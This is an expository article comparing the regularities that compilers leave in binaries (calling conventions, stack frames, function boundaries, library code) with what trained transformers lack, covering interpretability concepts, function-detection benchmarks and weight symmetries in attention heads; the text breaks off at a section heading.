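# Compiler conventions and library code in software reverse engineering, and what trained neural networks have in their place

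## Why are trained networks compared to compiled programs?

Software reverse engineering means working out how a program operates from its machine code, without the source code. Security analysts do it to study malware and look for vulnerabilities, and other engineers do it to patch or port software whose source they cannot get. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field with a similar task. Its researchers try to work out what a trained neural network computes from the very large collection of numbers that make it up. Many of them also call this reverse engineering, and some treat the network as a kind of compiled program.

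A compiled program has, or once had, a readable version that the analyst lacks, but a trained network never had one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. This difference matters for the comparison because reverse engineers rely heavily on regularities that compilers leave in programs, and no compiler produced the network.

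### Compilers, binaries and decompilers

A programmer writes source code in a language such as C, with named variables, loops and functions. A function is a piece of code that other code can call, passing it values (its arguments) and getting a result back. A compiler translates the source code into a binary, a program in the machine code that the processor runs.

*The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) describes the stages of compilation. The compiler checks the source code and turns it into an intermediate representation, a simplified form of the program that suits automatic rewriting. It then optimises that form, for instance by inlining, which copies a function's body into the place that calls it, so that no separate function remains there. Finally, the compiler generates machine instructions, and a linker joins them with other compiled pieces,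 including library code (ready-made functions that many programs share), into one executable file.

Compilation removes much of what makes source code readable. The processor doesn't use variable names or types, which tell the compiler whether a value is a number, a character or an address. It runs a loop as a jump back to an earlier instruction. Compilers can keep the names of functions and variables in the file for debugging, but vendors often remove them before release, leaving a stripped binary. Abusabha and Hwang also count function boundaries among the losses. The explicit labels are gone, but a function's instructions are usually still together in the file, and an analyst can often find where they begin.

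Decompilation turns machine code back into readable source-like code. A traditional decompiler such as Hex-Rays or Ghidra first splits the bytes into instructions and translates these into its own intermediate representation. It builds a control-flow graph, which maps the stretches of code that can follow one another, traces how values move through the program, infers types, and rewrites jumps as loops and if-statements. Some steps depend on knowing how compilers behave. A compiler idiom is an instruction sequence that a compiler emits for a common operation, such as a multiplication and a shift in place of division by a constant. A decompiler that recognises the idiom can restore the division. Hex-Rays also identifies known library functions by comparing code with stored patterns called library signatures. The dcc decompiler already combined idiom recognition with signature matching in the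 1990s.

### What a transformer computes

Most large language models are transformers, which take a text and score every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). This account follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which rewrites the usual equations in an equivalent form that is slower to run but easier to interpret.

The network first converts each token in the text to a vector, a list of numbers it learned for that token. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

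Layers alternate between two types. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and move information from one position to another. Write $x_i$ for the residual vector at position $i$. A head computes a score for each pair of positions,

$$s_{ij} = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K \, x_j ,$$

where $j$ is position $i$ itself or an earlier one. A function called softmax turns the scores for position $i$ into proportions $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The head then adds

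$$\sum_j A_{ij} \, W_O W_V \, x_j$$

to the stream at position $i$. The product $W_Q^T W_K$ is the head's QK matrix, and it determines where the head looks. The product $W_O W_V$ is the OV matrix, and it determines what the head reads there and writes.

Elhage and colleagues found an effect of this split in small models whose only layer is an attention layer. Some heads raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK matrix pairs "keep" with the current token, "in" or "at", while the OV matrix pairs "keep" with the prediction, "mind" or "bay". No part of the head handles all three words together, so a head that promotes the two correct phrases must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers call this a bug, and they found it by reading the weights, much as a reverse engineer might find one in a binary.

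The other type of layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the residual vector, passes it through a nonlinear function (the simplest one replaces negative values with zero) and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the result, to the residual vector. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual vector has dimensions. After the last layer, another matrix converts the final residual vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

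### Features, circuits and superposition

Anyone who has the model file can list its heads and neurons, but the list doesn't show what they compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes heads and neurons, which are places where computation happens, from features, which are hypotheses about variables that the model uses.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations (the numbers it computes while it runs). *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea its current form, based on work on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. It reports neurons that respond to curves at one orientation and others that respond to dog heads at any angle. It defines a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them, such as wheel and window features connected to a car feature. Language-model researchers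 use "circuit" a little more loosely, for any set of network parts and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation.

InceptionV1 also contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues looked for a subtle property shared by all three and concluded that there was none. Such polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

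A likely cause of these neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced it deliberately in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, it stored additional ones at other angles. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but rarely active features are seldom active at the same time.

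It is harder to tell whether large language models do the same, and the toy study generalises only cautiously. One reason to think they do is that a model must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, plus more abstract concepts, in a space that *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) puts at a few thousand dimensions at most. *Representational Capacity* (2026) points to more direct evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from which researchers have extracted millions of interpretable features, far more than its vectors have dimensions. The exact count may be off, because Barez and colleagues list duplicated and split features among the known faults of the extraction method, but it would have to be wrong by orders of magnitude for the features to fit without overlapping.

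### Olah's table of correspondences

The comparison with compiled programs grew up alongside this work. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, likened a network's weights to compiled assembly instructions, and its neurons to variables or registers (the small storage slots inside a processor). The fullest statement came a year later from Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal essay that sets out the parallels in a table. Apart from a row that pairs the two fields themselves, it has these entries:

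| In software | In a neural network |
|---|---|
| The binary | The parameters (weights) |
| The processor or virtual machine that runs it | The architecture |
| The contents of memory during a run | The activations |
| A variable, or a location in memory | A neuron, or a feature direction |

Olah's argument for the comparison starts from the size of the input space. A network accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by trying them out, and the same is true of an ordinary program. Reverse engineers can still understand a program because its code is a finite description of what it does on all inputs. A network's parameters are also a finite description. There may be hundreds of billions of them, but compiled operating systems are also very large, and people do eventually manage to understand them.

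The last row is the most important one in the essay. An instruction that adds five to a memory location means little until the analyst knows what the location holds. In a stripped binary, the analyst has to work that out, including where one variable stops and the next begins. Hardware makes this easier because processors operate on whole bytes, so programs tend to keep related bits together. Olah sees a rough counterpart in a network's nonlinear functions, which act on one neuron at a time and so encourage features to line up with single neurons. Researchers call such favoured axes a privileged basis. Features often fail to line up this way, though, which leaves polysemantic neurons that respond to several unrelated features.

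The table has no row for functions, calls or libraries, which are most of what a working reverse engineer would look for first. Their absence fits Olah's view that separable variables make understanding possible, while modularity only makes it easier.

Some researchers now use the software vocabulary almost literally. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate small trained transformers into RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The translation is exact under a simplifying assumption about one normalisation step, but the program is exponentially larger than the network. They then prune it, testing which parts affect the output, and accept a program if it gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. This often left a short, readable program, such as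 one that counts brackets, when the network had learned to handle inputs longer than those in training, but decompilation failed when it had not. So at least some trained networks contain something like a program, though these were small models trained on formal tasks.

### What reverse engineers look for

In December 2022 Neel Nanda, who had worked with Elhage on the transformer framework, published *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, notes of a call with Itay Yona, an expert in software and hardware reverse engineering. The notes describe one practitioner's habits and are not systematic evidence. Some of these habits surprised Nanda, who had assumed that the aim was to turn the whole binary back into source code. Yona said that this is extremely hard and rarely the goal, and that experts instead guess what the program is likely to do, look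 for the part that matters to them and skim the rest.

Skimming works because much of a binary comes from the compiler, the operating system or standard libraries rather than the program's own code. The analyst has to sift through this material to reach the part of interest, and unusual patterns help. In Yona's example, a program that handles images contains a large block of floating-point multiplication, which is rare in most code. If the code that reads image files calls that block, the block is very probably decompressing the image. Neither the multiplication nor the call would be enough alone to identify what the block does. This gave Nanda the idea of scanning large networks for the fingerprints of circuits already understood in small ones.

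In another of Yona's examples, Photoshop rejects a wrong serial number with a pop-up window. The analyst sets the debugger to halt the program whenever it opens a pop-up, types in a wrong number, and sees which call to a Windows function named MessageBoxA produced the message. The analyst then follows the call stack, the chain of function calls still in progress, back to the code that checked the number. Every step relies on a convention, since the pop-up comes from a shared library function with a fixed name, and the debugger can list the chain because each call leaves a record of where to return.

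Yona also named a large difference between the fields. Software mostly represents its inputs in standard ways, so an analyst knows roughly what an image looks like in memory, whereas a large part of the work of analysing a network is finding out how it represents its inputs.

Florian Magin, who had spent three years on automated reverse engineering at a research institute, replied that the notes left out the tools. Magin argued that manual work on binaries is feasible only because decades of engineering have gone into programs such as IDA, Ghidra and Binary Ninja. Before a human reads anything, these programs run an automatic analysis that can take hours on a large file. They build graphs of the binary's control flow and data flow, then use them to produce something close to C code. Later steps look for patterns in the graphs and replace each with a single larger unit. For example, a group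 of instructions might turn out to be an inlined copy of strcpy, the standard C function that copies a string. Magin suggested that interpretability would need the same kind of automation to cope with large models, and that induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it, might be a first step towards such units. Yona doubted that graphs had needed decades of tools but liked the idea of an IDA for neural networks.

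Magin added that compilers typically do not inline functions, to save space, and that a network probably would not keep its functions separate in this way. Compilers inline more often than this suggests. Abusabha and Hwang use inlining as their example of compiler optimisation, and they describe a tool, FUNCRE, that identifies inlined library functions. The decompiler DREAM, as one of its many steps, also looks for known library functions embedded in larger stretches of code and replaces them with calls. Both tools still have an advantage over someone reverse engineering a network, because the library functions they search for were written by people and exist elsewhere in a clean copy.

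Automatic analysis of binaries thus has known regularities to work from. Four of them matter most for the comparison with networks:

- **Function boundaries:** machine code falls into functions with a start and an end, which an analyst can study one at a time.
- **Calling conventions:** a fixed rule settles where a function finds its arguments, where it leaves its result and which registers it must preserve.
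- **Stack frames:** each call of a function has its own block of memory for local values and gives the block up when it returns.
- **Library code:** the same functions recur in many programs, so an analyst who has identified one can recognise it again elsewhere.

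## How do function boundaries, stack frames and calling conventions make a binary readable?

The rules that make a binary readable come from its application binary interface (ABI), a published low-level standard that lets separately compiled code work together. Linux on x86-64, the instruction set of most Intel and AMD processors, uses the System V ABI. *When Function Signature Recovery Meets Compiler Optimization* (Lin and Gao, 2021) summarises its calling convention. The caller passes the first six integer or pointer arguments in the registers rdi, rsi, rdx, rcx, r8 and r9, in that order, and any further ones on the stack. The function returns its result in rax. It may overwrite the argument registers, but if it uses certain others, including rbx and rbp, it must restore their old values before it returns.

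### Six instructions, line by line

Take this C function, in which `long` means a 64-bit integer:

```c
long f(long a, long b) { return g(a) + b; }
```

An optimising compiler can turn it into six instructions. Where an instruction has two operands, the first one receives the result.

| Instruction | What it does | What an analyst can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| `push rbx` | Saves rbx on the stack | Functions must preserve rbx, so f is about to use it. |
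| `mov rbx, rsi` | Copies rsi into rbx | f reads rsi before writing to it, so the value came from the caller as the second argument. f needs it after the call, because g may overwrite rsi but must preserve rbx. |
| `call g` | Runs g, then continues with the next line | f has not changed rdi, so its own first argument is already in the register for g's first argument. |
| `add rax, rbx` | Adds rbx to rax | f has not written to rax, so rax holds g's result. |
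| `pop rbx` | Restores rbx | f has finished with the register. |
| `ret` | Returns to the caller | The sum is still in rax, so it is f's return value. |

This gives a function that takes two arguments, passes the first to another function and adds the second to the result. It matches the original C code except for the names and the exact types, which are uncertain because a 64-bit register can hold either an integer or a memory address.

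The analyst can't tell from these six instructions whether g takes one argument or two. The second line copies rsi but does not clear it, so b is still in rsi, the register for a second argument, when f calls g. The compiler could have produced the same code from `g(a, b) + b`. To find out, the analyst looks inside g. If g uses the value in rdi and never reads rsi before overwriting it, g almost certainly takes one argument.

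*DeCompCert* (2026), a decompiler for 64-bit Arm processors, automates this reasoning. It infers a likely parameter when a function reads an argument register before writing to it, and a likely return value when a caller uses the result register after a call. It passes these findings back and forth between functions and their callers until it finds nothing new. The same machine code can fit more than one signature (the number and types of a function's arguments and the type of its result), so the decompiler ranks the possibilities and tries to validate them.

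A calling convention lets the analyst understand most of f before reading g. Otherwise, the analyst would have to read all of g, and everything that g calls, to find out where the result is and whether b is still in rbx.

### Local variables in a stack frame

The optimised f hardly uses memory, because it can keep b in a register. A function with more local values needs a larger stack frame. Many functions set one up with a short opening sequence called a prologue. *ASSEMBLAGE-DEEPHISTORY* (2026), a dataset of programs in many different builds, includes a typical one:

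```
push rbp
mov  rbp, rsp
sub  rsp, 0x30
```

The stack grows towards lower addresses, and the register rsp holds the address of its most recent entry. The first instruction saves the caller's rbp. The second copies rsp into rbp, which then serves as the frame pointer, a fixed point in the frame. The third lowers rsp by 0x30 (48) bytes to make room for local values. From then on, the caller's rbp is at the address in rbp, the return address is eight bytes above it, and the local values are below it.

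An analyst can turn these offsets into variables. Suppose an unoptimised version of f stores a at rbp−8 and b at rbp−16. Any later instruction that reads rbp−16 is then reading b, and a disassembler can give that location the same name throughout the function. This works even if the function calls itself, because each call has its own frame and b is at the same offset in all of them. The distance to the next offset suggests how large a variable is, although four neighbouring eight-byte slots might be four variables or one array.

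Optimisation makes stack offsets less useful. *Beyond the Edge of Function* (2025) reports that compilers keep most variables on the stack without optimisation (-O0), but keep most in registers at -O1 and put still more there at higher levels. A register can hold different variables at different points in a function, so the analyst has to follow the values instead of relying on a fixed location.

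Optimising compilers also often omit the frame pointer and locate variables relative to rsp, which changes with every push and pop. An analysis tool then has to work out how far rsp has moved at each instruction. In *Towards Optimal Use of Exception Handling Information for Function Detection*, Pang, Yu and colleagues (2021) found that angr did this correctly about 94% of the time and Dyninst about 95%.

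### How tools find functions

An analyst may not know in advance where each function starts, because stripping a binary removes the symbol table, which lists functions' addresses and names. Analysis tools then make up placeholder names, such as sub_FFB80 in an example from *SK2Decompile* (2025). Stripping doesn't change the instructions, so the calls, prologues and register use remain.

Calls are the most direct evidence of where functions start. A disassembler can start where the program starts, follow the possible paths through the code, and treat the target of every call as the start of another function. This also works on optimised code, but it misses functions that the program reaches only through indirect calls, which take the target address from a register or from memory. Tools resolve few of these calls. *iResolveX* (2026) reports that IDA found 16% of the targets in a set of benchmark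 programs and Ghidra found 11.8%. The method can also miss functions reached by tail calls. When a function ends by calling another, the compiler may replace the call and the return with a plain jump, which looks like a jump within the same function. If the compiler has inlined every copy of a function, the binary contains no boundary for it.

Tools search the remaining code for byte patterns that usually mark the start of a function, such as the prologue above. Prologues are highly repetitive. In *Padding Matters*, Springer, Schmitz and colleagues (2025) counted 470,317 functions with a prologue in the Chromium browser's main library, but only 1,982 different prologues once they ignored constants and addresses.

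Stripping leaves this evidence in place, but optimisation can remove it. *XDA* (Pei, Guan and colleagues, 2021) shows a function in the text editor Vim that IDA recognised at one optimisation level and missed at the next, where the compiler had removed the prologue. The optimised f would also be hard to find by its prologue, because the only instruction left in it, `push rbx`, is a single byte that occurs in many other places.

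The best evidence on Linux comes from records that compilers write for exception handling. When a C++ program throws an exception, it goes back through the chain of callers until it finds one that can handle the error. At each step it discards a stack frame and restores the registers that the function had saved. This process, called unwinding, requires a record of each function's start and length, its frame size at each point and the location of any saved registers. The record for f would give a length of 14 bytes. It would also show that the frame grows by eight bytes after `push rbx`, that those bytes hold the old rbx, and that the frame shrinks again after `pop rbx`.

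Pang and colleagues explain that the System V ABI for x86-64 requires these records, and that C programs have them even though C has no exceptions. *B-Side* (Thévenon, Nguetchouang and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCC and LLVM include them by default and that they remain in stripped binaries.

Pang and colleagues measured how complete the records are. They compiled 179 open-source programs into 1,352 binaries, using GCC and LLVM at four optimisation levels, and intercepted the compilation to learn where each function began. The records covered 1,103,832 of 1,105,278 function starts, or 99.87%. Most of the missing functions had been written directly in assembly language.

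The records also produced 34,772 false starts, nearly all from functions that the compiler had split into distant parts, each with its own record. The researchers' tool, FETCH, combines the records with call targets and joins two parts if the jump between them does not look like a tail call. This left 2,659 false starts. FETCH missed about 0.04% of functions, while IDA, which did not use the records in this comparison, missed about 13%. Prologue patterns were almost useless when added to records and call targets. Ghidra's patterns found no further functions, and angr's found eight real ones and 4,128 false ones.

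An ordinary Linux binary therefore contains a nearly complete list of its function boundaries, even after stripping. Such lists are less dependable elsewhere. 64-bit Windows programs have a similar structure, but Pang and colleagues' preliminary estimate was that it covers at least 70% of functions. Springer and colleagues note that malware in particular may lack these records.

### How accurate function detection is

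Springer and colleagues tested eight tools on 32-bit and 64-bit Windows versions of the Chromium library and of Conti, a ransomware program whose source code had leaked. Together these files contain 1,092,820 function starts, which the researchers identified from debugging files that they withheld from the tools. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of reported starts that are real) with recall (the share of real starts that the tool reports).

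They then changed the padding, the filler bytes that compilers put between functions. Compilers usually start functions at addresses divisible by 16, so a 14-byte function like f would typically have two bytes of padding after it. The processor never executes these bytes, and replacing them with random values does not affect how the program runs. The results for 64-bit Chromium were:

| Tool | Approach | F1, original padding | F1, random padding |
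|---|---|---|---|
| IDA | Hand-written rules | 98.44% | 94.06% |
| DeepDi | Machine learning | 97.00% | 65.71% |
| SMDA | Hand-written rules | 95.54% | 88.58% |
| Ghidra | Hand-written rules | 92.48% | 92.27% |
| Nucleus | Control-flow analysis | 88.52% | 29.71% |
| XDA (retrained) | Machine learning | 86.98% | 11.50% |
| Recurrent neural network | Machine learning | 84.66% | 18.99% |

The eighth tool, rev.ng, had not finished processing Chromium after seven days. XDA and the recurrent network had evidently learned to detect the padding more than the functions themselves, and retraining them on randomly padded programs did not solve the problem. Nucleus failed because it decodes the whole file in sequence, so it read the random bytes as instructions and misread the start of the next function. IDA lost only about four points. *EXHIB* (2026), a benchmark for recognising similar functions, also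 uses IDA to extract functions, on the grounds that it finds their boundaries most accurately.

High scores for learned tools should be read with particular care. Pei and colleagues reported an F1 score of 99.0% for XDA across 3,121 binaries. On one set of 64-bit Windows programs they reported 99.4%, but Springer and colleagues got 82.68% when they ran the published model on almost the same data. Each byte could be labelled as the end of one function or the start of another, but not both, so XDA could not mark both boundaries when one function directly followed another. Correcting the labels and retraining raised the score to 93.66%. Pei and colleagues also say that the score of an earlier learned tool, ByteWeight, fell from a reported 97% to 65% once the test programs no longer overlapped with the training programs.

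Hand-written rules can also depend on familiar compilers. *Evaluating Disassembly Errors With Only Binaries* (2025), which tests five disassemblers, suggests that many of them are tuned to the output of particular compilers. *CORNUCOPIA* (Singhal, Pillai and colleagues, 2022) tested this dependence by producing valid but unusual binaries. It compiled 191 programs from the Debian Linux distribution for four types of processor, using version 12 of the compiler clang. Cornucopia chose its own combinations from nearly 900 compiler options, rather than the fixed sets that standard optimisation levels switch on. A fuzzer, a program that generates random variations of an input, repeatedly altered these combinations and favoured those that produced new machine code. Running for six hours per program and processor type, it produced 308,269 different binaries.

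The researchers ran angr, Ghidra, IDA and Radare on a random sample of 18,316 of these. All four tools found every function boundary in only 19.97% of the binaries, and at least two tools made a mistake in 42.15%. Singhal and colleagues write that no tool succeeded on that 42.15%, but this can't be right, because by their own counts IDA failed on only 26.34% of the sample. The figure varied by processor, from 16.01% on x86-64 to 61.79% on MIPS, a processor design common in network equipment.

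These failure rates are compatible with IDA's score of 98.44% on Chromium because Singhal and colleagues counted a whole binary as a failure if a tool got any boundary wrong. A tool could find 98% of the functions in every binary and still fail on all of them. In one MIPS program with 172 functions, IDA found 158, Radare found 100 and angr reported 182, while Ghidra identified all 172 correctly. An analyst could read most of that program with IDA's output, but would have to find the other functions by hand.

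### Recovering arguments from optimised code

Finding a function is easier than finding out what arguments it takes. Lin and Gao compiled 1,344 C and C++ programs with GCC and clang at optimisation levels from -O0 to -O3, then compared the signatures that three tools recovered with the true signatures from the compiler and debugging information. One of the tools, TypeArmor, is a security program that blocks suspicious indirect calls by counting arguments.

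TypeArmor's developers reported that it counted arguments correctly for 83.26% of functions and 79.19% of the calls they examined. When Lin and Gao compiled the same programs with newer compilers, which optimise differently, these figures fell to 72.89% and 72.27%. On more complicated programs, the figures fell to 63.74% and 69.36%, even with the original compiler version.

Unused arguments were the largest source of error in counting a function's arguments from its own code. The function jpeg_free_large takes three arguments but uses only the second. Optimised code never reads the other two, so a tool that looks for reads counts only two arguments, up to the last one read. Unoptimised code doesn't cause this error because it reads every argument, used or not.

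Calls cause the opposite difficulty. In the worked example, no instruction in f puts a into rdi before the call to g, because a is already there. Lin and Gao give an example of an indirect call with four arguments and no instruction that sets any of them. They describe such cases as violations of the calling convention, but the arguments are still in the registers the convention specifies, and the compiler has only left out instructions that the tool searches for.

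Optimisation sometimes makes a function's arguments easier to identify. Unoptimised code often uses argument registers for temporary values, which a tool may count as extra arguments, and optimisation removes many of these. Unoptimised code also copies all of a function's arguments to the stack, which makes an ordinary function look like one that accepts any number of arguments, such as C's printf. Lin and Gao's revised rules reduced that mistake from 3.3% to 1.2% of functions in unoptimised binaries, and to 0.1% in optimised ones.

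A later tool, ReSIL, uses a neural network to count arguments. Lin (2024) reports that it raised accuracy at -O1 from 84.83% to 92.68%, and that the network relied most on the instructions that access arguments, which a human analyst would also check.

The Cornucopia binaries were much harder. Singhal and colleagues compared argument counts for 490,288 functions whose boundaries all four tools had found correctly. At least two tools gave the wrong count for 49.70% of them. The share was 62.11% on Arm and 22.07% on x86-64, where all four tools were right for about half of the functions.

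Better tools cannot remove all of these errors, because different source code can produce the same evidence in the binary. Lin and Gao give three cases. An unused argument looks the same as no argument. The integer zero looks the same as a null pointer, an address that refers to nothing. A value in an argument register may be either an argument or a temporary value. The first case matters little to someone who only wants to know what a function computes, since an unused argument does not affect the result.

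Losing the source types matters more when an analyst needs to know which functions an indirect call can reach. In the C++ programs that Lin and Gao compiled with clang at -O2, a typical indirect call had 702 possible targets when they ruled out only functions whose addresses the program never stores. Matching the recovered signatures reduced this to 270, and using the full source types reduced it to 44. The source types rule out more targets because they distinguish pointers to different data structures, which are all 64-bit numbers in machine code.

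## Why do compilers follow conventions, and why does training not need them?

Compilers follow a calling convention because a function and its caller are often compiled by different compilers, or by the same compiler at different times. An x86-64 processor does not enforce the convention. Its call instruction would work just as well if every function took its arguments in different registers.

### Code that has to fit other code

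A C compiler works on one compilation unit at a time, a source file and the declarations it includes. When it translates the function f from the worked example, g may be in another file, or in a library that someone compiled years ago. The compiler has g's name and types but not its instructions, so it can't determine which registers g uses. It can still set up the call correctly, because the compiler that produced g followed the same ABI. The linker later fills in g's address without checking that f and g follow the same register conventions.

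Someone may even replace g after f has been compiled. GCC's manual mentions debugging versions of the memory allocation functions, which can replace the ordinary ones when a program loads. By default, GCC therefore assumes that the functions a shared library exports may be replaced, and it avoids inlining them or optimising their callers based on their code.

### Compilers' exceptions for private functions

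If compilers follow the convention because of outside code, they should be free to drop it for functions that outside code can't reach. *AMD64 ABI Draft 0.99* (2007), an early version of the System V rules for x86-64, allows this. It requires its calling sequence only for global functions and recommends it, where possible, for functions that other compilation units can't reach. In C, `static` makes a function private to its file, as long as the program does not pass its address elsewhere.

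Compilers use this freedom. LLVM's reference manual describes a convention called fastcc, which lets the compiler pass arguments in whatever way makes calls fast, without conforming to an external ABI. The optimiser applies it automatically. Debian's *fastcc.ll*, a copy of one of LLVM's tests, checks that private functions switch to fastcc, except one explicitly marked with another convention. Caller and callee must still use the same convention, or the program's behaviour is undefined.

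GCC has an option called interprocedural register allocation, which is on at -O2 and above. If the compiler has already translated g in the same compilation unit, it knows which registers g overwrites and need not save the others. Suppose that g is private, too large to inline, and never touches rsi. The six instructions of f could then shrink to three:

```
call g
add  rax, rsi
ret
```

The value b stays in rsi throughout. An analyst who relied on the ABI would misread this code, because the ABI lets a called function overwrite rsi. The addition would look like a bug or like a use of a second result that g returned in rsi. The analyst has to read g to find out that rsi still holds b.

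At -O3, when some callers always pass a function the same constant, GCC can also create a specialised clone with that constant built in. It keeps the general version for callers it can't identify, so the binary contains two similar functions where the source code had one.

A compiler can normally make these private arrangements only within a single compilation unit. In *IPRA, interprocedural register allocation, question*, a thread on LLVM's mailing list, a developer explains that the compiler can't pass register information between modules, but that link-time optimisation gets around this by first merging the source files into one large module. The compiler can then make private arrangements across most of a program.

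When a compiler departs from the conventions, the program becomes harder to change or inspect. GCC's manual warns that anyone who patches a function in a running program must also patch every function that the compiler optimised using knowledge of its body. *Implement -fstrict-calling-conventions*, a patch for the operating system illumos, calls GCC "overly willing to violate the ABI" for local functions on 32-bit x86, where it passed arguments in registers and most debuggers could not follow them. The patch turned that behaviour off by default.

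### A network as a single compilation unit

Ordinary training does not have to fit together parts that were made independently. Each training step computes an error from the output of the whole network and adjusts the weights of every layer to reduce it. No layer has to work with a layer from another network, so the network is like a single compilation unit in which every function is private. Engineers do sometimes join two trained networks, but they usually train an adapter for that particular pair.

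The parts of a network still have to agree with one another. If an early layer writes a feature along some direction of the residual stream, a later layer must read from that direction. But any direction will do if both layers use it, and fastcc requires the same kind of match between caller and callee.

So far this is only an argument from software, but we can test part of it mathematically. If a network's weights can change in many ways without affecting any output, then an objective that depends only on the outputs has the same value for every version. If training still tends to produce some versions more than others, the cause must be something other than the objective.

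### Changing the coordinates of queries and keys

In the formula for a head's scores, researchers call $W_Q x_i$ the query and $W_K x_j$ the key, so each score is the dot product of a query and a key. Take any invertible matrix $A$, replace $W_Q$ by $A W_Q$, and replace $W_K$ by $A^{-T} W_K$, where $A^{-T}$ is the inverse of $A$, transposed. The product that determines the scores becomes

$$(A W_Q)^T (A^{-T} W_K) = W_Q^T A^T A^{-T} W_K = W_Q^T W_K ,$$

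so every score stays the same. If the head also adds constant bias vectors to its queries and keys, they need the same treatment, as *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) spells out.

A head with two-dimensional vectors is enough to check this. Let

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A^{-T} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

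The new weights are

$$A W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A^{-T} W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ -4 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the residual vectors at positions 1, 2 and 3 are (1, 0), (−1, 2) and (1, 1), and the head attends back from position 3.

| | Original weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Query at position 3 | (1, 2) | (5, 2) |
| Key at position 1 | (2, 0) | (2, −4) |
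| Key at position 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Score for position 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Score for position 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Angle between the two keys | 90° | 153° |

The head behaves identically in both versions, but a researcher who compared the keys would call them unrelated in one and nearly opposite in the other. This can affect working software. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that a memory-saving rule that discards stored keys according to the angles between them would discard different keys in two versions of the same model. The paper proposes a distance that avoids this by measuring how much the scores change, on average, when one key replaces another.

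Gradients have a similar problem. Doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ leaves the attention scores unchanged, but it halves the gradient for $W_Q$ and doubles the one for $W_K$. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that a ranking of heads by gradient size can therefore change even when the network's function does not.

Many current models, including the Llama and Qwen families, have less of this freedom because they use rotary position encoding (RoPE). Before taking the dot product, such a model groups the coordinates of the query and the key into pairs and rotates each pair through an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair has its own speed. The score then depends on the distance between the two tokens,

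$$s_{ij} = x_i^T W_Q^T R(i-j) \, W_K \, x_j ,$$

where $R(i-j)$ contains one two-dimensional rotation for each pair. After the replacement, the middle of this expression is $A^T R(i-j) A^{-T}$. It equals $R(i-j)$ at every distance only if $A^T$ commutes with all the rotations, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. A matrix that mixes pairs with different speeds does not commute with them. Within a pair, only another rotation and a uniform rescaling do. The matrix $A$ in the example is a shear, so it would change the scores of a RoPE model.

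*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) derives the same restriction. Without RoPE, a head with 128-dimensional queries can use any invertible 128-by-128 matrix, which leaves 16,384 numbers to choose freely. With RoPE, it can choose only 64 angles and 64 scale factors. RoPE also makes a pair with a given number turn at the same speed in every head of the model. This makes the pairs the closest thing inside a transformer to numbered registers, though RoPE fixes only how a pair responds to position, not what else it represents.

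RoPE doesn't affect the head's value and output matrices. Replacing $W_V$ by $B W_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_O B^{-1}$ leaves $W_O W_V$ unchanged for any invertible $B$. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* counts more than 1.1 million redundant dimensions of this type in a 110-million-parameter transformer without RoPE. The figure fits a model with 12 layers of 12 heads and 64 dimensions per head, since $12 \times 12 \times 2 \times 64^2$ is 1,179,648. That is only about 1% of the parameter count, but the redundancy affects the coordinates of every query, key and value.

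An analyst can avoid the problem by studying the products, the QK and OV matrices, instead of the four separate weight matrices. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, treat the two products as the standard description of a head. *Generic Fibers and Functional Dimension of Multi-Head Attention* supports this choice by proving that, apart from exceptional weight settings, attention without position encoding has no hidden symmetries beyond these changes of coordinates and the reordering of heads.

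Bento's own results suggest that quantities unaffected by the change of coordinates can be informative. Using only the weights, he measured how strongly RoPE can alter each head's QK matrix. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, induction heads tended to have low values, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74, but many other heads had low values too.

### Reordering neurons and rotating the residual stream

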